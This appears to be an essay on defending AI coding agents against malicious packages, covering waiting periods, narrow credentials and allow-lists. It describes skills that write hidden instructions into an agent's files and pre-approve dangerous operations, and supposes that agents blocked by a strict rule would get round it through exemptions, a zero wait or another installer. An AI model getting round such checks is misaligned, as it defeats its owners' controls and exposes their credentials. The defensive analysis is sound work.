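Deleting the sandbox stops any malware still running there, but it doesn't undo changes to anything the agent keeps between tasks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill can write to the instruction files that an agent loads in each session, where the agent can't tell the skill's additions from the user's own. A skill can also change the agent's configuration, for example to approve dangerous operations in advance or redirect its network traffic. If a harness copies these files from one sandbox to the next, the changes survive even after the user removes the skill.

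### What a short-lived agent should leave behind

Suppose that a public advisory names two malicious versions a day after the attack. A developer can look in the package cache on their laptop, which is where Claude found the malicious LiteLLM package for the engineer at FutureSearch. An agent's sandbox may have existed for ten minutes and disappeared along with its cache, lockfile and command history. To find out whether the advisory matters, its owner needs a record stored somewhere else, ideally where code in the sandbox can't change it. The record should include:

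- the exact version and checksum (a fingerprint of the file) of every package, including dependencies that nobody requested by name
- the registry or address that supplied each one
- the time of each install and the command or program that started it
- the skills and tool servers the agent loaded, with their content at that moment
- every credential that code in the sandbox could have read

A company can't tell from a package name alone whether an agent was infected. More than half of the LiteLLM installs during the attack took older, harmless versions, but a company that knew only that its agents had used LiteLLM would have to treat all of them as infected. Even the version may not be enough to tell. According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.8 ran its malware during installation with pip, while 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. A log of the commands run after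 the install would help show whether an agent with 1.82.7 had triggered the malware.

The list of credentials determines what the owner has to replace. Trent recommends replacing every secret within reach, from a clean machine, before investigating in depth, because attackers kept access in earlier incidents when some secrets were not replaced. The owner then needs the install time to search the cloud provider's activity logs for the period when the package was present. The search is much easier if each task had its own credential, since any use of that credential after the task ended is suspicious. If hundreds of agents shared one key, the attacker's requests would be mixed in with theirs.

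### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox limits how much malware can reach, but it doesn't make a malicious install less likely. An agent that requests LiteLLM during an attack gets the same version inside a sandbox as outside it.

Two agents that make the same install have the same chance of infection, but how much they can lose depends on what they can access. An agent running in a developer's everyday account might hold a cloud administrator's key and a token for publishing packages. An agent running in a fresh sandbox, with a token that can only read one repository and expires after an hour, can lose little more than that repository's contents and any other data the task put in the sandbox.

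Short-lived credentials help mainly against attackers who store them for later use. PyPI recommends short-lived publishing tokens because an attacker can use a long-lived one well after stealing it. The LiteLLM attack, for example, came five days after the Trivy attack. But a worm can use a token immediately, as the TanStack malware did with a publishing credential it took from a running build. Against that kind of attack, what the token allows matters more than when it expires. An agent that only writes and tests code does not need permission to publish it.

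Network limits can keep malware from sending out what it finds, but they are hard to make strict enough. The Nx malware, for example, posted stolen credentials to GitHub, which many coding agents need to reach. Trent also advises blocking the internal address where cloud machines can request temporary credentials, unless the task requires it, because an agent that starts with no cloud key may otherwise still be able to get one.

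Sharing credentials undoes much of the benefit of a faster takedown. In the example with 1,000 agents, 50 installs an hour include the hijacked package, or one every 72 seconds if evenly spaced. If all the agents hold the same key, the attacker will probably have it within a minute or two of publishing the malicious version. Even the fastest first alert among the hijacks of well-known packages, at about 20 minutes, would come too late to protect that key. If each agent has its own narrow credential, a malicious install exposes only that agent's credential, and a takedown after 20 minutes instead of 3.1 hours would cut the number of such installs from about 155 to 17.

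## Waiting periods and other checks before an install

Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit what malware can take once an agent has installed it. A waiting period, also called a cooldown or minimum release age, makes the agent less likely to install malware in the first place. It blocks any version younger than a set age, which gives the registry time to remove malicious versions.

### How a waiting period picks a version

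Suppose a project accepts any version of a library from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0, and the registry offers 1.4.0 (three months old), 1.4.1 (ten days old) and 1.5.0 (two hours old). A fresh install would normally get 1.5.0. With a one-day waiting period, the package manager does the following:

1. It asks the registry for the library's versions and their publication times.
2. It keeps the versions that fit the project's range.
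3. It drops those published in the last 24 hours.
4. It picks the newest one left, 1.4.1.
5. It repeats these steps for each of that version's dependencies.

The last step matters because attackers can hide malware in a dependency, as in the axios attack. None of the steps involves inspecting the code. Age is measured from the version's publication date, so a hijacked release of a ten-year-old library counts as new.

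npm and PyPI record when each version was uploaded, but other sources have less reliable dates. Nesbitt, in an overview of waiting periods across package managers, points out that the update tool Dependabot dates a GitHub Actions release by its underlying commit. A version that someone prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. Git also lets people choose the date of a commit, so an attacker could make new code look old.

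### Which tools wait by default

pnpm and Yarn added waiting periods in September 2025, Bun followed in October, and npm in February 2026. For Python, uv, pip and Poetry now have one, and so does Bundler for Ruby. Cargo's version was still experimental in August 2026. Go, Composer (PHP) and Dart were still discussing the idea when Nesbitt last updated the overview, which found no discussion at all for Maven, Gradle or Swift.

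An option helps only if someone turns it on, so a tool's defaults matter more. The table lists the defaults reported in the tools' announcements or other published accounts.

| Tool | What it does | Default wait |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Installs JavaScript packages | None as of July 2026 |
| pnpm 11 and later | Installs JavaScript packages | One day |
| Yarn 4.15 and later | Installs JavaScript packages | One day for new projects |
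| Deno 2.9 and later | Runs JavaScript and installs packages | One day |
| Dependabot | Proposes updates to projects on GitHub | Three days, except for security updates |
| Renovate's "best practices" settings | Proposes updates | Three days for npm packages |
| Snyk | Proposes updates | 21 days, which users can't change |
| VS Code | Updates editor extensions automatically | Two hours, except for some trusted publishers |

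According to Robert, pnpm introduced a default waiting period in version 11.0.0, released on April 28, 2026, while npm left its own waiting period off. Yarn (2026) announced its one-day default in May, the week after the TanStack attack. Deno's *Supply chain* describes a 24-hour default that users can change in a project file or with a command-line option.

VS Code's delay applies only to automatic updates, so someone who installs an extension for the first time still gets the newest version. The delay is also only two hours, while the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace stayed available for about 11 hours.

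### Strict and loose rules

Sometimes no version in the requested range is old enough. A strict rule then stops the install with an error, while a loose rule installs a younger version. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* explains that the built-in one-day wait is loose so that existing projects keep working. If the user sets a waiting period, the rule becomes strict, even if that period is also one day.

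| What the agent requests | Strict one-day rule | pnpm's default one-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| A range that includes an older version | Installs the older version | Installs the older version |
| Exactly the version published an hour ago | Refuses | Installs it |
| A package that first appeared an hour ago | Refuses | Installs it |

pnpm's default works well against most hijacked releases, because a popular library nearly always has an older version that fits. Against a brand-new look-alike package, it does nothing. If an attacker registers a misspelled name at noon and an agent requests it at 12:04, there is no older version to choose, so pnpm installs the malware. A strict rule would refuse the package until noon the next day. If it is still online then, the strict rule lets it through as well. An attacker who controls when victims see the name, for example in a fake job assignment, can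 simply upload the package two days early.

The loose rule can also have a lasting effect. When a version is too new, the rule makes pnpm add it to the project's list of exemptions and install it anyway, according to the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3. If an agent commits the updated list with its other changes, everyone who later works on the project inherits the exemption.

That release also made pnpm recheck the versions in an existing lockfile and stop if one breaks the rule. This covers lockfiles created during an attack. Bundler instead accepts whatever the lockfile lists, so that a new waiting period doesn't break old projects.

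### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

William Woodruff argued for waiting periods in November 2025 with a review of ten supply chain attacks. Nesbitt reports that eight of them had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, quotes Woodruff's caveat that waits "won't stop all attackers".

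Santos-Grueiro replayed the 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, while a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. A three-day wait would have done as well as seven, since the longest known case lasted 2.5 days. The one-day result may be slightly too low, because many of the removal times are upper limits.

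The two reviews probably share some attacks, and both overrepresent well-known ones. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a similar review of 21 widely reported incidents to justify Dependabot's three-day wait, but gives no exact count of the incidents that waiting would have stopped. Waiting may work less well against attacks on lesser-known packages. In the broader census of npm advisories, 17% of the malicious versions had no advisory within a week, although npm may have removed many of them sooner.

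pnpm's documentation is more optimistic and states that registries usually discover and remove malicious releases within an hour. The well-known hijacks with published timelines took longer. According to GitHub, the malicious chalk and debug releases of September 2025 were live for roughly two hours, and the LiteLLM versions lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes. A one-day wait leaves plenty of room for this error, but a one-hour wait would not.

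A one-day wait would have blocked all but five of the 41 releases, and pnpm's optional rule against weaker publication evidence would have blocked those five. But Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the five lacked publication evidence.

### Attacks blocked and exposure removed

Counting blocked attacks can make a waiting period look better than it is. In the earlier example of ten attacks, nine lasted 3 hours and one lasted 60 hours. A one-day wait blocks the nine short ones, but the tenth becomes installable after 24 hours and stays available for another 36. The wait therefore stops 90% of the attacks but removes only 59% of the exposure (51 of 87 hours). A three-day wait removes all 87 hours.

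Any practical waiting period does little against long-lived malware. If a malicious package stays up for 300 days, someone who waits seven days after a package's release could still install it on 293 of them, so the wait removes 2.3% of the exposure. For fabrice, which stayed up for more than 1,300 days, the same wait would remove about 0.5%.

How much this matters depends on what people install. In the previous section's mix of malware, where 90% of packages last 3 hours and 10% last 300 days, a seven-day wait removes only 2.7% of the total time malware is available. But if one in ten of those packages is a hijack on the scale of LiteLLM, the same wait blocks about 94% of malicious downloads. Waiting periods are therefore most useful to an agent that mainly installs popular libraries. An agent that often takes unfamiliar package names from repositories or skills also needs another check.

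### Late security fixes

A waiting period delays urgent fixes as well as malicious releases. If a library's maintainers fixed a serious flaw two hours ago, an agent observing the waiting period will install an older version that still has the flaw.

Most tools make exceptions so that waiting periods don't delay security fixes. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). It also overrides pnpm's and Yarn's own waiting periods for those updates, since a project's settings could otherwise block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts the wait when the version in the lockfile has a security advisory. According to its changelog, npm 12 shows a warning when the waiting period blocks a fix that npm's security check would otherwise install.

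Automatic exceptions like these depend on an advisory, so if maintainers release a fix quietly and publish the advisory three days later, the fix has to wait like any other release. A day with a known flaw usually matters less than a day with malware for an agent working in a temporary sandbox, but it may matter more for a public website under active attack. In that case, someone should be able to approve the fix by its exact version.

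### Attackers who wait too

An attacker who knows that many people wait a week can write malware that stays inactive for eight days. GitHub acknowledges that its default three-day wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

The last of these seems too pessimistic. The TanStack releases came through the project's own build system, but outsiders spotted them within about half an hour. A one-day wait would have blocked them if npm removed them within the day. Whether a wait helps depends on how soon someone finds the malware, however the attacker got in.

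Dormant code is a real weakness of waiting periods, but the wait gives scanners and researchers time to read the code, and the project's maintainers may notice a release they didn't make. An attacker can't avoid this by publishing a harmless version first and adding the malware later, because every new version starts its own waiting period. Dormant code can still be hard to recognize, since a package may contain only a small routine that downloads a second program, and the attacker can keep that program off the server until the wait is over. A delayed attack also won't be exposed by crashing someone's laptop on the first day, as the malicious LiteLLM release was.

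Delaying an attack also has disadvantages for the attacker. A stolen publishing token may stop working within days if its owner replaces it, and a worm that stays inactive for a week can't spread through 170 packages in an evening.

### Who finds malware if everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that waiting periods work only because other people don't use them. Those people become unpaid testers, and the people who wait stay safe because the testers get hacked first. If everyone waited a day, the malware might go unnoticed until the second day, and the wait would achieve nothing.

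This is true only if detection depends on victims. In four of the six hijacks with a known first alert, people or companies that search for malware helped raise that alert. Heffner's *Patch fast let it bake* reports that Socket flagged the axios attack about six minutes after publication, roughly half an hour before the first public alert. On PyPI, the volunteer Kamil Mankowski's tools often report a malicious upload within 30 minutes. Socket and Mankowski's tools would still work if ordinary users waited before installing.

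But users raised the alarm about Nx, and at least one of the LiteLLM reports came from a victim. Without early installs, both attacks might have lasted longer. Scanners might have caught them an hour or two later, or the problem might have shown up only on a real machine. There are too few cases to tell, and a few fast scanners don't show that early users contribute nothing.

For now, plenty of people don't wait, but most of them never agreed to go first, so the fairness problem remains. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, is more open about this. New software first goes to a branch called unstable and usually moves to the testing branch after 2 to 10 days. People who choose unstable know that they get everything early.

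Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for inspecting each release and holding back only the suspicious ones, rather than making every release wait. Sonatype, which sells a tool that does this, accepts a short wait as a safety net. Its approach avoids delaying harmless releases, but the scanner has to be right at the moment of the install. A wait gives that scanner, other scanners and people more time to detect a malicious release.

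### Adoption and mistakes in the settings

insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting periods solve the problem and grants only that they are easy. Paterson disputes even that, because every package manager has to add the feature and every project has to turn it on.

The best adoption figures come from *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* by Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026). They started with GitHub's 10,000 most popular repositories and found 1,462 that were active and used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot introduced its waiting period, 135 of these (9.2%) had adopted it. The largest monthly increases came in March and April. The axios attack at the end of March may have contributed, but they didn't test this.

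A repository can set a different wait for each type of package. Of the 244 general waiting periods in the study, 157 (64%) were seven days, and the rest ranged from 2 to 42 days. Seven days may be popular partly because zizmor, a tool that checks projects for security problems, warns about shorter waits by default. Warnings from such tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security reasons. No repository permanently removed its waiting period.

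These figures predate July 2026, when Dependabot began waiting three days by default, so a much larger share of its users now wait. But the wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so it has no effect when an agent runs `npm install` in the same repository.

Mistakes in the settings can also turn off a wait without anyone noticing. Nesbitt counts at least 14 names for the option across tools. One repository in the adoption study had `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot didn't wait at all. Until version 12, pnpm silently ignored a misspelled waiting-period option in a project's settings. It now reports the mistake, and in some projects it stops with an error.

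Another mistake involves pnpm's check on publication evidence, which users can turn off for releases older than a chosen cutoff. In 157 of the 588 public repositories that set both this cutoff and a waiting period, the cutoff was no longer than the waiting period, so the check never applied to releases that were old enough to install.

### Settings an agent inherits or can change

An agent's waiting period may come from the package manager's default, the machine's settings or the project's settings. A developer may have configured a laptop carefully, but an empty sandbox would lack those settings. Project settings are less trustworthy because whoever wrote the project chose them. An unfamiliar repository could set Deno's wait to zero, and an agent running an ordinary install there would use that setting.

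The agent can usually change these settings too. When a strict rule stops an install, the agent sees an error, and coding agents generally try to fix errors. It might add the package to the exemption list, set the wait to zero for one command, switch to npm or download the file directly. Each of these would look like ordinary troubleshooting in a log. pnpm closes one loophole by rejecting a project setting that puts the current time more than ten minutes ahead of the real time, but it can't stop an agent from using another program.

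A company that wants a rule to hold should therefore enforce it outside the sandbox. It could use a server like the community-run gem.coop for Ruby, which shows only packages that are at least 48 hours old to users who add `/cooldown` to its address. If the company ran such a server and blocked other sources, its agents couldn't shorten the wait.

### Tasks that need a new release

Most tasks work just as well with last week's version of a library, but some need a newer release. A user may ask for a feature that came out today, or an agent may need an internal package that a colleague published ten minutes ago.

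pnpm allows exemptions for a single version, a whole package or everything a company publishes under its own name. Exempting internal packages makes sense if outsiders can't publish them. For a public library, an exemption should name one exact version, because an exemption for the whole package would also admit the next hijacked release. Cargo's experimental design has no exemption list. The user requests an exact version, and Cargo records it in the lockfile.

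An agent may also receive contradictory instructions. If a strict waiting period blocks new releases while the dependency checker YUL requires the newest one, the agent could alternate between trying to satisfy each rule until it found a way around one.

The same trade-off applies to updates to the agent's own software. OpenCode had about 18 releases a week, so a seven-day wait would leave it about 18 versions behind. A one-day wait would leave it two or three versions behind and would still protect against most of the hijacks in the 12-attack study.

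### Code from outside the registry

A waiting period can't help if the package manager has no publication date to check. Installs from a Git repository or a direct web address may bypass the waiting period. Skills that contain instructions for the agent to download a program, as the Paperclip skills did, also bypass it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that npm 12 blocks packages from Git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them. By default, pnpm 11 blocks such sources only for indirect dependencies, so it still installs a package that the agent itself requests from a Git address.

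Some company mirrors don't pass on publication dates, and pnpm by default skips the age check for any package without one. A company that routes all its agents through such a mirror to make them safer could therefore lose the waiting period. The setting `minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime: false` makes pnpm refuse those packages instead.

It is easier to apply a waiting period to tool servers if their launcher downloads them from a registry. The malicious LiteLLM version that Cursor's tool server pulled in was six minutes old, so a launcher that required versions to be at least a day old would have chosen an earlier one.

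### Allow-lists, mirrors, lookups and human approval

An allow-list permits only packages that someone has approved, either by name or by exact version. Approving names blocks look-alikes and invented packages, but not a hijacked release of axios, which still has the approved name. A list of exact versions also blocks the hijacked release, but someone must then approve every update. The table compares these checks with a strict waiting period.

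| Check | New hijacked release of a popular package | New look-alike | Malware that has been up for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict one-day wait | Usually blocks it | Blocks it for a day | Lets it through |
| Approved names | Lets it through | Blocks it | Blocks it unless someone approved the name |
| Approved exact versions | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it unless someone approved the version |
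| Malware lookup | Misses it until a database lists it | Misses it until a database lists it | Blocks it if someone has reported it |

A malware lookup and a waiting period complement each other. Malware databases lag behind public reports, so a lookup is weakest on a package's first day, when a one-day wait would block the install. After that, the lookup can catch packages that someone has reported but the registry hasn't removed. Neither check would stop a package like fabrice before someone reported it. A list of approved names would, unless someone had approved the misspelled name by mistake.

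An internal mirror is a company's own package server. It can apply the waiting period, the list and the lookup in one place, where an agent can't change them. But the company has to make sure the mirror also deletes packages that the public registries remove, which several public mirrors failed to do. Otherwise it would keep supplying the malware to every agent in the company.

GitHub recommends lockfiles, limited permissions for tokens in automated builds, disabled install scripts where possible, and a review of updates before a project accepts them. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* tells its developers to turn off install scripts and set a three-day wait in npm. It recommends Yarn over pnpm because pnpm runs code from a project's `.pnpmfile` even when the user has disabled scripts. This is a serious gap for an agent that sets up unfamiliar repositories, because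 that code comes with the repository and no waiting period applies to it.

If a person had to approve every install, approval would quickly become a formality. An average npm package brings in dozens of others, and a developer who sees a familiar name like LiteLLM has little reason to refuse. Approval is more useful for unusual requests, such as a package the company has never used, a source outside the registry or an exemption from the waiting period. The request should show facts a person can judge quickly, including when the version appeared, where it comes from and why the agent can't use an older one.
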